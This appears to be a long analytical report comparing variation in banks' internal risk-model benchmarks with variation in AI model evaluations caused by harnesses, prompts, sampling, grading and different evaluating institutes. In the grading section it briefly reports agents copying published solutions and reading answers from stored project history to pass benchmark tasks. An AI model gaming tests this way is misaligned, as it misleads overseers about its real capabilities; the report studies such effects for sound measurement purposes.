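The EBA published the results of its 2025 exercise in June 2026. The exercise covered all the EU banking groups with approved internal models for market risk, which were 43 banks from 13 countries. The average IQD was 14% for VaR, 27% for stressed VaR and 43% for the incremental risk charge. An IQD of 14% means the upper-quartile bank reports about a third more risk than the lower-quartile bank, and an IQD of 43% means it reports two and a half times as much.

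| Average IQD | Market value | VaR | Stressed VaR | Stressed VaR, banks using 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | 2% | 18% | 32% | 18% |
| Interest rates | 3% | 12% | 21% | 14% |
| Currencies | 3% | 11% | 26% | 11% |
| Commodities | 14% | 15% | 21% | 12% |
| Credit | 1% | 17% | 36% | 29% |

The last column shows the clearest cause of disagreement. When the EBA kept only the 22 banks that had taken their stress period from 2008–2009, the average spread in stressed VaR across the five asset classes fell from 27% to about 17%. More than a third of the spread therefore seems to come from the choice of crisis. EU rules allow that choice, and a bank that trades mostly government bonds has good reason to pick a different crisis than a bank that trades shares.

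The causes of the spread in VaR are harder to isolate, because the banks' stated methods are similar. Two-thirds of them use historical simulation, which replays past market movements on today's positions. More than half use the minimum lookback period of one year, and about three-quarters give every day in the period equal weight. Yet VaR varies almost as much among the banks that use historical simulation as it does across the full sample. The EBA also calculated VaR itself from the daily profits and losses that these banks had simulated, so that the final steps were the same for all of them. Excluding commodities, where the data were poor, the average IQD was 13% for the EBA's figures and between 14% and 15% for the VaR figures that all the banks reported.

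Most of the disagreement therefore arises earlier, when banks simulate the profits and losses, as it did in the Basel Committee's second exercise. The EBA suggests that this happens because some models leave out certain risks and because banks apply past market movements differently. Suppose an interest rate once rose from 1% to 1.5% and now stands at 4%. A bank that applies the absolute change adds 0.5 percentage points and gets 4.5%, while one that applies the relative change increases the rate by 50% and gets 6%. Both methods are common, and the second implies a far larger loss on a bond.

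Some banks have permission to use their models only for general stock market movements, not for risks specific to one company, but they still have to report figures for the equity portfolios. Among the 26 banks with permission for both, the average IQD for equities was 10% instead of 18%. Partial permission may therefore explain some of the lowest figures for the Bayer shares.

Supervisors' multipliers contributed little to the spread. Of the 43 banks, 31 had a multiplier above the minimum of three, and one had 5.63, but when the EBA set them all to three, the IQD of an approximate capital requirement fell only from 21% to 19%. The EBA does not estimate how much of the spread comes from misread instructions. Banks corrected many mistakes during the exercise, but the EBA accepts that some errors may remain undetected.

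Stressed VaR was lower than ordinary VaR in 12% of cases, although a model should normally show larger losses in a crisis. The EBA regards a clear mismatch between the two as a likely data error. But the result could also be correct, because a crisis that was bad for a bank's real portfolio may have been mild for the test position.

The average IQD for VaR rose from 18% in 2020 to 27% in 2021, then fell to 21% in 2022, 16% in 2023 and 14% in both 2024 and 2025. The EBA attributes the 2021 rise to the market turmoil of the pandemic, which raised all the risk figures and exaggerated the differences between models. It attributes the later fall to calmer markets, clearer instructions, a stable set of portfolios and the corrections that banks sent in during the exercise. None of these makes the models more alike, so the fall is weak evidence that they have converged.

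### The same positions under one prescribed formula

Banks also calculate a capital requirement for the same positions using the standardised approach, which regulators prescribe in detail. Each bank works out how much a position's value would change if a price or interest rate moved slightly. It then assigns this sensitivity to a category, such as consumer goods companies, multiplies it by the category's fixed risk weight and combines the results using fixed correlations. The EBA expects banks to get almost identical results, apart from minor differences in market data and valuation. The standardised approach can therefore serve as a control for the internal models, because most of the spread in its results should come from errors and different readings of the rules.

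The average IQD under the standardised approach was 8% in 2025, down from 16% in 2022. For VaR it was 14%. It is tempting to conclude that error and misinterpretation account for 8 of those 14 points and modelling for the other 6, but results for individual portfolios show why the subtraction doesn't work. These five illustrate the range:

| Portfolio | IQD of VaR | IQD under the standardised approach |
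|---|---|---|
| Bayer shares | 17% | 0% |
| Option on the Euro Stoxx 50 share index | 10% | 7% |
| UK government bond | 10% | 41% |
| Telefónica bond and default insurance | 11% | 46% |
| Two opposite gold forwards | 47% | 7% |

The results for the Bayer shares fit the theory. Half of the banks' standardised figures fell between €82,405 and €82,476, so the banks could identify, price and classify the shares. Nearly all of the spread in their VaR figures for the shares must therefore come from the models. For the bond and the Telefónica portfolio, however, the banks' figures differed far more under the prescribed formula than under their own models. The formula allows errors that an internal model doesn't.

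An instruction about currency risk, meant to make the results easier to compare, made them harder to compare for the UK government bond. The banks' estimates of how the bond responds to interest rates had an IQD of only 1%, but some banks included a currency component in their figures and others left it out, so the lower quartile was about 76,000 and the upper quartile about 182,000. The EBA calls this kind of spread artificial because it expects banks to treat currency risk correctly in their real calculations.

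The Telefónica portfolio combines a bond legally issued by a subsidiary, Telefónica Emisiones, with a contract that insures against default by the parent, the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. Some banks entered the parent as the issuer for both positions. The formula then treats the positions as more closely related and lets them offset each other more, which greatly lowers the capital requirement.

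Banks also disagreed on how to classify Bayer. In a portfolio of options on its shares, 29 banks put the company under consumer goods, which has a risk weight of 30%, but two put it under basic materials, at 40%. The higher weight alone raises the requirement by a third. A year earlier, five banks had chosen basic materials. Because so few banks were involved, the choice had little effect on the IQD.

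The IQD can be low even when a bank's result is far from the median, as the gold portfolio shows. This portfolio consists of an agreement to buy gold in six months and another to sell the same amount in twelve. Some banks assigned both contracts to the same maturity, so the two cancelled out almost completely. The lowest requirement was about 61,000 and the median was about 403,000, yet the IQD was only 7%.

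The EBA also tested whether banks apply the formula itself correctly. It gave them validation portfolios with the sensitivities and categories already filled in, so they only had to do the final calculation. The IQD was zero for most of these portfolios, though not every bank got the same answer. In one case the typical result was about 1,050 and the highest was 4,925. Only ten banks submitted results, about a quarter of those that should have taken part, and they may well have been the ones most confident in their software.

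The spread grows as banks have more to decide. It is close to zero when they only apply the formula, 8% on average when they also supply the inputs, and 14% when they use their own models. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the validation portfolios and the banks that reported them differ from the rest. But the design would transfer easily to AI benchmarks. If every developer graded the same file of model answers with its own harness, any spread in the scores would come from the grading.

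A prescribed formula helps only if the inputs also agree. In the Basel Committee's second exercise, ten banks also assessed positions in securitised debt, using both internal models and a standardised charge. The Committee found that the standardised charge varied more than any of the modelled measures. Every bank used the same formula for the charge, but each relied on its own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default and how much a default would cost.

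The standardised approach will soon matter more than the internal models it is compared with here. The EBA expects most of the banks to switch to it for their capital requirements and is not collecting results from internal models in 2026.

### Potential and actual variation

No bank holds the test portfolios, so the exercises may provide little evidence about banks' real capital. The regulators largely accept this limitation. The Basel Committee and the EBA both refer only to potential variation, and the EBA warns against inferring from the results that a bank's real capital requirement is too low.

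Hypothetical portfolios can differ considerably from banks' real positions, so results on them can mislead. In the Basel Committee's second exercise, one charge on securitised debt was subject to a minimum. This minimum determined the charge in only 4 of 68 cases on the test portfolios, but four of the ten banks told the Committee that it determined the charge on their real positions.

Hypothetical portfolios can exaggerate how much banks' results differ on real ones. A bank may have left a risk out of its model because it rarely trades the product concerned. National supervisors gave the EBA 36 reasons why banks had deviated from the benchmarks, and 6 of these were that the test portfolios did not resemble the bank's own. Real portfolios are also far more diversified than a single holding of shares, and in the Basel exercises, diversification brought banks' results closer together.

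Hypothetical portfolios can also understate the variation between banks' results. The EBA's positions are mostly simple, and the Basel Committee found some evidence that complex products produce more variable results. Supervisors also sometimes require extra capital for exotic trades that a model handles badly. A test portfolio cannot capture these additions because they depend on what the bank actually owns.

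The EBA answers that the exercise helps supervisors decide which banks and portfolios to examine. It considers the test portfolios generally relevant to the larger banks, and in 2019 it added simpler instruments for the smaller ones. This limited claim seems defensible. If one bank's model estimates the risk of the Bayer shares at a third of another bank's estimate, the supervisor has reason to ask why, even though the effect on the bank's capital depends on how many such shares it owns.

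### Agreement and correctness

Another objection is that banks' results might agree because the banks copy one another. The EBA publishes the median and quartiles for each portfolio, and many of the instruments are reused from year to year. A bank that wants to avoid questions from its supervisor therefore knows roughly what to report, and there is no correct VaR to check its figure against.

The published figures show little sign of copying, though they cannot rule it out. The average IQD for VaR halved between 2021 and 2025, but for the incremental risk charge it has stayed between 42% and 49% since 2020. Banks aiming for the published medians could have done so for both measures. Calmer markets and better instructions explain the pattern at least as well as copying does.

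There is better evidence that banks can agree on a wrong answer without copying. The EBA believes that the lower figures for the Telefónica portfolio came from banks that had entered the wrong issuer. The median of 23 banks was €25,610, near the lower quartile of €24,428 and far below the upper quartile of €66,296, so at least half of the banks seem to have made the same mistake, and the benchmark reproduces it. By the EBA's usual rule, any figure above about €78,200 would count as an outlier. The highest remaining figure was €77,623, so a bank that had followed the instructions came closer to being flagged than those that had entered the wrong issuer.

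The Basel Committee sees value in some diversity among models, but after the second exercise it proposed to fix several modelling parameters, including the calibration period and the weighting of past data, which would make models more alike. The EBA does not require banks to match the median. National supervisors assessed 39 of the banks and found that 14 deviated from the benchmarks, but they accepted the explanations of 12.

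The most convincing reply is that supervisors can also compare VaR with a bank's later losses. If losses exceed the bank's daily VaR too often, its multiplier goes up, whatever other banks have reported. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on two or three days in a trading year, so supervisors will soon detect a model that greatly underestimates the risk of the bank's real portfolio. This check is impractical for the incremental risk charge, because a bank should expect losses to exceed it only about once in a thousand years. Comparison with other banks is therefore one of the few checks available for the incremental risk charge, which is also the measure on which banks disagree most.

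## AI experiments that change only the test conditions

Anyone can pay to use most AI models and can download some, so researchers can keep a model's weights (its learned parameters) fixed, change one thing about the test and measure how much the score changes. A bank supervisor cannot easily do the equivalent, which would be to run one bank's internal model on another bank's systems. For comparing developers, whether all the models' scores shift together matters even more than how far they shift, because an anchor model can correct only for a shift they share.

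### The wording of the task

The wording of a task can affect whether a model solves it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a widely used set of coding tasks, including one that asked for code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led a careful reader to return "Sample.app". No system had ever solved the task, but all five systems did once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending.

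A defect like this lowers every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. Prompt style can affect some models more than others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gave three models the same 15 customer-service tasks, using four scaffolds that differ mainly in how they prompt the model. All three models did worst with the scaffold that makes them write out their reasoning before each action. Another scaffold, which puts worked examples in the prompt, tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With so few tasks, this second result is fragile. Sonnet's score rose from 73% to 87% when one of its runs was repeated exactly.

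### Harness, scaffold and tools

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The first figure comes from the benchmark's maker, Scale Labs, whose *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard gives 45.89%, plus or minus 3.6 points.

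The second figure is harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, and the current version of that page no longer lists it. An April chart by Quesma (2026) includes the same 55.4% but labels it self-reported. Joobandi's *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (2026) reports that Augment Code, which makes a rival agent, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on the same 731 tasks and got 49.75%. Augment had no incentive to make Claude Code look good, but its result would cut the effect from 9.5 points to about 4, which is close to the margin of error on Scale's figure alone. Scores for the standard scaffold also differ. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, a page that collects published results, gives Opus 4.5 51.6%, apparently with the same SWE-agent scaffold that Scale used. The 9.5 points are therefore a difference between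 two organisations' runs, and the scaffold may account for less than half of it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which is better evidence. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked bug-fixing tasks, and ran everything twice. The improved harness retries failed tool calls and condenses the growing session record, while the minimal one does neither. The full harness does both, and also checks the model's work at every step and can return to an earlier state.

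| Tasks solved | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores and three very different harnesses. All the models improved with each step from one harness to the next, so much of the harness effect is a shift they share.

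Zhang and colleagues also checked, for each pair of models and each pair of harnesses, whether the same model led under both harnesses. In six of the nine cases, it did not. Three of these six reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail when the same model ran them again. At that rate, chance alone would give the average of two runs on 100 tasks a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 points. The full harness added 9 points to GLM-5.1 but only 1.5 to Kimi K2.6, which is the clearest sign that harnesses help some models more than others. That 7.5-point difference is 2.2 times what chance would typically produce, but it is also the largest of nine such differences. The harness experiment is therefore good evidence that harnesses affect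 scores, but weaker evidence that they change how models rank.

Another of their examples supports the opposite conclusion from the one they draw. They say that adding a search tool called WarpGrep reverses the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. Morph, which makes the tool, reports that it added between 2.1 and 2.2 points to every model tested. A gain that uniform can hardly change the order unless only one of the two models gets the tool.

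Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects when they ran three downloadable models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of their revised benchmark. GLM-5.3's score differed by 0.9 points between its best and worst scaffolds, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

Two differences in design probably explain most of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve about 96% of the tasks in all three scaffolds, which leaves little room for improvement. The scaffolds are also all finished products, and Dan and colleagues did not limit the number of steps, whereas Zhang's minimal harness lacks basic functions and stops after 50 steps. Even among finished products, the effect of changing scaffolds differed by model. Moving from OpenCode to Pi lowered Inkling's score by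 7.5 points and left GLM-5.3's unchanged. Inkling came last in all three scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold could affect only the order of the other two models, whose scores were close.

#### General assistants and web agents

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested five models with each of three scaffolds on 139 questions for general assistants, with three attempts at each. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a full plan before acting. The largest effect was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the second scaffold. Some of that gap may be due to tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor.

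The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, so tool differences don't affect the comparison between them. On the harder questions, in the study's figures, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 78% to 75% with the three roles, but Gemini led by 86% to 82% with the advance plan. There were only 86 harder questions, so either lead could be due to chance. Even so, an organiser's choice between these two scaffolds would have determined which model ranked first on those questions.

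The study predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffold. That held for Anthropic's three models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the most capable, had the largest gap. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, seems to support the prediction for coding, with a range of 20 points for the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only about 4 for "Claude Opus 4/4.5". But the second range mixes two models, so it doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

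The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run at Princeton University, tests many models in shared scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues quote its results on 50 coding tasks, where replacing SWE-agent with HAL's general-purpose scaffold cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet's lead stayed at 22. The same adjustment would therefore correct both scores, but it would not correct o4-mini's, which changed by nearly 48 points.

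Hardy and colleagues reanalysed HAL's data to measure how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models. On their scale, 1 means that two scaffolds rank the models identically. The estimates range from 0.15 on the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. These estimates are imprecise because HAL used only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and the plausible range for Online-Mind2Web extends up to 0.58. Hardy and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold often changes which tasks a model solves without changing its total score much. Two developers could therefore report the same score for the same model but get different results on a large share of the individual tasks.

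Results that agree closely across a few scaffolds may not agree with results from the next one. The *CORE-Bench Hard* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) reports that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in HAL's own scaffold. HAL then declared the benchmark solved.

### Budgets and attempts

Scale Labs' page lists GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro as 23.3% in the launch text and 41.8% on the leaderboard, where the model used a high reasoning setting. According to the leaderboard's footnotes, some runs had a cost limit and at most 50 turns, while others had no cost limit and up to 250 turns. The bigger budget and the reasoning setting probably explain much of the rise, although Scale doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI describes progress on the benchmark as a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the starting point is GPT-5's launch score, part of this progress came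 from more generous test conditions.

Time limits can also affect how models rank. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the limit in 78 runs, and 13 of those failed. At most, more time would have turned all 13 into passes and raised its score from 94.9% to 96.9%, level with GPT-6 Astra instead of three places below it. A limit in minutes also makes scores depend on the speed of the provider's servers as well as the model's ability.

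A limit in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) avoids this problem, but its effect depends on the scaffold. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, with similar accuracy in both. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. A tight common limit would therefore hurt GLM-5.3 in every scaffold and Kimi K3 mainly in mini-SWE-agent. Raising the limit may help less than expected, because the typical failed run was already 1.6 to 2 times as long as the typical successful one.

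The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times in the same set-up on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and passed the other 16 only sometimes. Its score is 97% if one success in five is enough, but 47% if it has to succeed every time.

Rules for repeating failed runs raise the same issue on a smaller scale. In their scaffold experiment, Dan and colleagues repeated an attempt once if it had timed out or crashed without passing. A repeat could only turn a failure into a pass, so the rule helped most where runs timed out most often. The GAIA study repeated runs that had broken down for technical reasons, but never runs that gave wrong answers.

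### Sampling and serving

An AI model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when nothing changes between runs. They ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and collected 60,000 attempts. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

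Runs can differ even at temperature 0 because servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change how the arithmetic is rounded. Occasionally the rounding changes which token the model chooses. An agent may then open a different file and take a completely different approach from there. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) reports that runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. It calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

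The noise varies a lot between tests. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), nine models had standard deviations of 0.8 to 3.5 points over three runs on SWE-bench Verified. *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated an unchanged starting agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks and found standard deviations of 4.5 to 20.8 points. The highest was on PinchBench, where a single run is a poor measure of the agent's performance.

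Faults in the serving system are worse, because they can affect only one developer's models. During the GAIA study, Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own published software could not read, which spoiled hundreds of attempts. Opus completed only about 80% of its attempts at the harder questions in the two planning scaffolds, while the models from Google and OpenAI completed all of theirs. The study's headline result, a 28-point effect for Opus, excludes the spoiled attempts. Counting them as failures reduces the effect to 14 points, even though the weights were the same throughout.

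### Reading and grading the answer

A harness has to find the answer in a model's output before grading it. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, one program that read test results assigned some to the wrong file and dropped failures, which affected 47 tasks. The grader also failed when an agent had sensibly updated a file that the hidden tests needed to replace. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way. Dan and colleagues regraded the same patches with a repaired grader, which eliminated those failures.

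The revision as a whole changed scores far more than most scaffolds do. Morph lists scores that developers reported for models on the original benchmark, and four of those models also have scores on the revised one.

| | Original benchmark | Revised benchmark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64.8% | 87.2% | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 95.5% | +30.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 92.4% | +29.0 |
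| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 93.2% | +30.0 |

Three of the models gained about 30 points, which looks like a common shift. Haiku gained only 22 and fell from first place to last. The cause isn't certain, because Dan and colleagues also dropped 89 faulty tasks, ran the tests themselves, and used mini-SWE-agent for Haiku but the developers' scaffolds for the other three.

Some graders also accept answers that the model has copied. With open internet access, one leading model copied published solutions in 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved only 237 of those tasks when Dan and colleagues blocked the site it had copied from, a difference of 16% of the benchmark. Because copying helps only the models that do it, no common adjustment to the scores can correct for it. Morph describes an audit by Datacurve that flagged Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for reading solutions out of the project's stored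 history in more than 12% of the tasks reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

Many benchmarks use another AI model as the judge, and people then have to check the judge. Dan and colleagues used AI agents to look for faulty tasks, and 23 engineers reviewed all 200 that the agents flagged. The engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of them, often because the agents had wrongly flagged harmless instructions as giving the answer away. A judge can still be consistent. In the five identical runs of *AgentLens*, 60% of the variation in the overall score came from whether the agent finished the task, and less came from the judge's marks. But a consistent judge can be unfair, because one biased toward a particular style would favor the same models every time.

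### One harness for all, or each developer's best

An organiser who wants comparable scores can require the same harness for every model. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every model works through a plain command line in a scaffold called Terminus-2. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison discusses a leaderboard that similarly gives every model the same system prompt. He considers this important for a fair comparison, but notes that it leaves out the quality of the different harnesses and of prompts written for a particular model.

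A common harness removes differences in effort, but it suits some models better than others. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* collects scores for the same models in several scaffolds.

| | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
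| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

With SWE-agent as the standard, Sonnet comes second of the six and Qwen last. With mini-SWE-agent, Qwen comes second and Sonnet last. Many of the gaps in the middle column are smaller than ordinary run-to-run noise, but Sonnet's 7.6-point drop is not. One possible reason is that a model trained on thousands of coding sessions in a particular scaffold may learn that scaffold's commands and conventions. A standard harness that resembles the scaffold would then favour that model. These scores can't show whether this happened here, and there is still little evidence that models generally do better in scaffolds like the ones they trained in.

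Alternatively, each developer can use whatever set-up works best. The score then measures both the model and the developer's effort, so developers with more engineers will tend to look better. A low score can mean either a weak model or too little work on the set-up. According to the survey of agent design, vendors' own scaffolds give an advantage of 2 to 4 points among Claude and Gemini models of the same generation.

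A common harness shows which model does better in that harness, which is useful to a company that plans to put different models into its own software. A best-effort test shows what a developer can get out of its model, which is useful to a customer who will buy the whole product. Best-effort testing is also better for applying limits on dangerous capabilities, because a plain harness may not show what the model can do with good tools. But a developer has little reason to try hard on a test of dangerous capabilities. The result from a common harness can then serve as a minimum, because a developer that scores lower with its own setup has evidently not made its best effort.

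Some leaderboards mix the two designs. On the revised SWE-Bench Pro, most Claude and GPT models ran in their developers' scaffolds, while Gemini and the downloadable models ran in mini-SWE-agent. Scale Labs names the scaffold and reasoning setting next to each model, so readers can see that the leaderboard ranks whole systems. The older leaderboard was less uniform than it looked, because only its top five models used mini-SWE-agent.

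### What has to stay still

All these conditions can change while the weights stay the same, so a freeze has to cover them too.

The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every task, has to stay fixed. So does the *reasoning setting*, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers. Hardy and colleagues, for example, treat GPT-5 with high reasoning and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning as two different models. The GAIA study's plan, published in advance, called for reasoning to be on, but it was off during the runs. That was fair to all five models, but the scores are for different systems from the ones planned.

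*Tools* are harder to freeze, because some run on the provider's servers. In the GAIA study, the common search tool passed each query to the model provider's own search service if it had one. Claude and Gemini could therefore get different results from nominally the same tool, and a provider could change its service at any time. *Safety filters* can also block a run regardless of what the model would have produced, as they did in 28 attempts in that study. If a provider tightens its filters during a test, later scores may fall.

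The *serving version* includes the servers' software and the numerical precision of the weights. Morph advertises that it runs open models at 16-bit precision, but it also describes a test in which a team at the research institute imec used 8-bit versions. Two participants who both report a result for "GLM-5.3-Flash" may therefore have run slightly different versions of it.

A model's name does little to guarantee that the model stays the same. The GAIA study had to specify dated versions of two of its five models because their plain names are aliases that the provider can point at newer versions. Google offered no dated version of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Morph's page mentions two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0423 and 0731, but gives a SWE-Bench Pro score only for 0423. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 from its coding agent Codex and moved GPT-5.4 users to a GPT-5.6 model, but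 the agent was still called Codex.

Harnesses and tests can also change while keeping the same name. Mini-SWE-agent let agents find the solution in a project's stored history until its maintainers fixed this in March 2026. Morph notes that Scale hasn't said which version of the harness produced its results. Since September, a researcher who downloads SWE-Bench Pro with the default settings gets the 642 revised tasks instead of the original 731.

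Such changes are hard to detect from scores alone. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 scored 49.75% in Augment's test in February and 55.4% on Quesma's chart in April. Anthropic may have improved Claude Code in between, the testers may have used different settings, or some of the difference may be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point change would take about nine runs, so a participant who repeats the test once would probably miss it.

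## Several evaluators testing the same AI model

If several organisations test the same version of an AI model and get different scores, the difference must come from the evaluators or from chance. These exercises are the closest thing in AI to an interlaboratory study. Most come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya.

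### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the exercise as a trial of the process. Each institute chose its own prompts, settings and software and recorded its choices.

The three institutes used similar methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The institutes then shared their code and read the model's outputs together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's score rose to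 96.2%.

Singapore's first run therefore counted nearly three times as many errors as its second. Singapore could easily have missed the fault if it had tested alone, since 90% is a believable score. In a self-run test, the same fault would have made the model look weaker.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving the instructions and got 82.7. Nobody had made a mistake, so the 9.4-point difference between the UK and the US mostly reflects how they prompted the model.

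The earlier worked example assumed that test conditions shift developers' scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard deviation of the institutes' scores was 4.7 points on SQuAD and 3.4 on GSM8K, falling to 0.9 on GSM8K after the repairs, so the assumption was not pessimistic. But three evaluators give only a rough estimate. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times the estimate. The agreement on GSM8K after the repairs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the institutes repaired their software after seeing each other's scores.

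### Dividing the work in 2025

The next two exercises were much larger but revealed less about differences between evaluators, because the institutes divided the work instead of repeating it. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes the second exercise, in which the network tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules.

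Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests to check whether the computing environment affected the results. The UK ran all of a separate set of hacking tests. The network found that agreeing on prompts and scaffolding in advance saved time that the pilot had spent reconciling results. Testing a model this way is sensible, but it removes the differences between evaluators that an interlaboratory study would measure.

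The institutes still differed in grading. An AI judge marked every response, and people at each institute checked its marks in the languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. The most common reason was that the judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

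The correct grade sometimes depended on the grader's country. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses and found that a prompt involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents in two strands (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The first strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, once per model. Human graders disagreed with one AI judge on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreements this large could easily hide a modest difference between two models.

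In the second strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two downloadable models on 119 hacking tasks. They started from a common baseline of ten attempts per task, then each varied different settings. The exercise therefore measures the effect of the settings better than the effect of who runs the test. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents worked around the missing tool.

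Model E's average score on one benchmark fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's changed little. This difference is probably because Model F ran with two further settings that rule out unlikely words. (The report's closing recommendations name the two models the other way round.) An organiser who sets the same temperature for every participant may therefore still create different conditions for their models.

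### One test built twice

The closest thing to an interlaboratory study came in June 2026. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report that the Singaporean and Korean institutes independently built the same test of AI agents. It has 12 everyday tasks, such as handling a refund or welcoming a new employee, in which the agent comes across information it must not pass on. The institutes used the same three models, marking criteria and AI judge, and ran every task ten times with each model.

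Each institute wrote its own software. Singapore used mock or locally installed tools, while Korea connected some tasks to live services. Both had another AI model play the user. In Singapore's version this simulated user talked directly with the agent, but in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything.

Adding up the published counts for all 12 tasks gives these results:

| | Model | Singapore | Korea |
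|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness criteria met | A | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| | B | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| | C | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Safety criteria met | A | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| | B | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| | C | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| Runs fully correct and safe | A | 19.0% | 17.5% |
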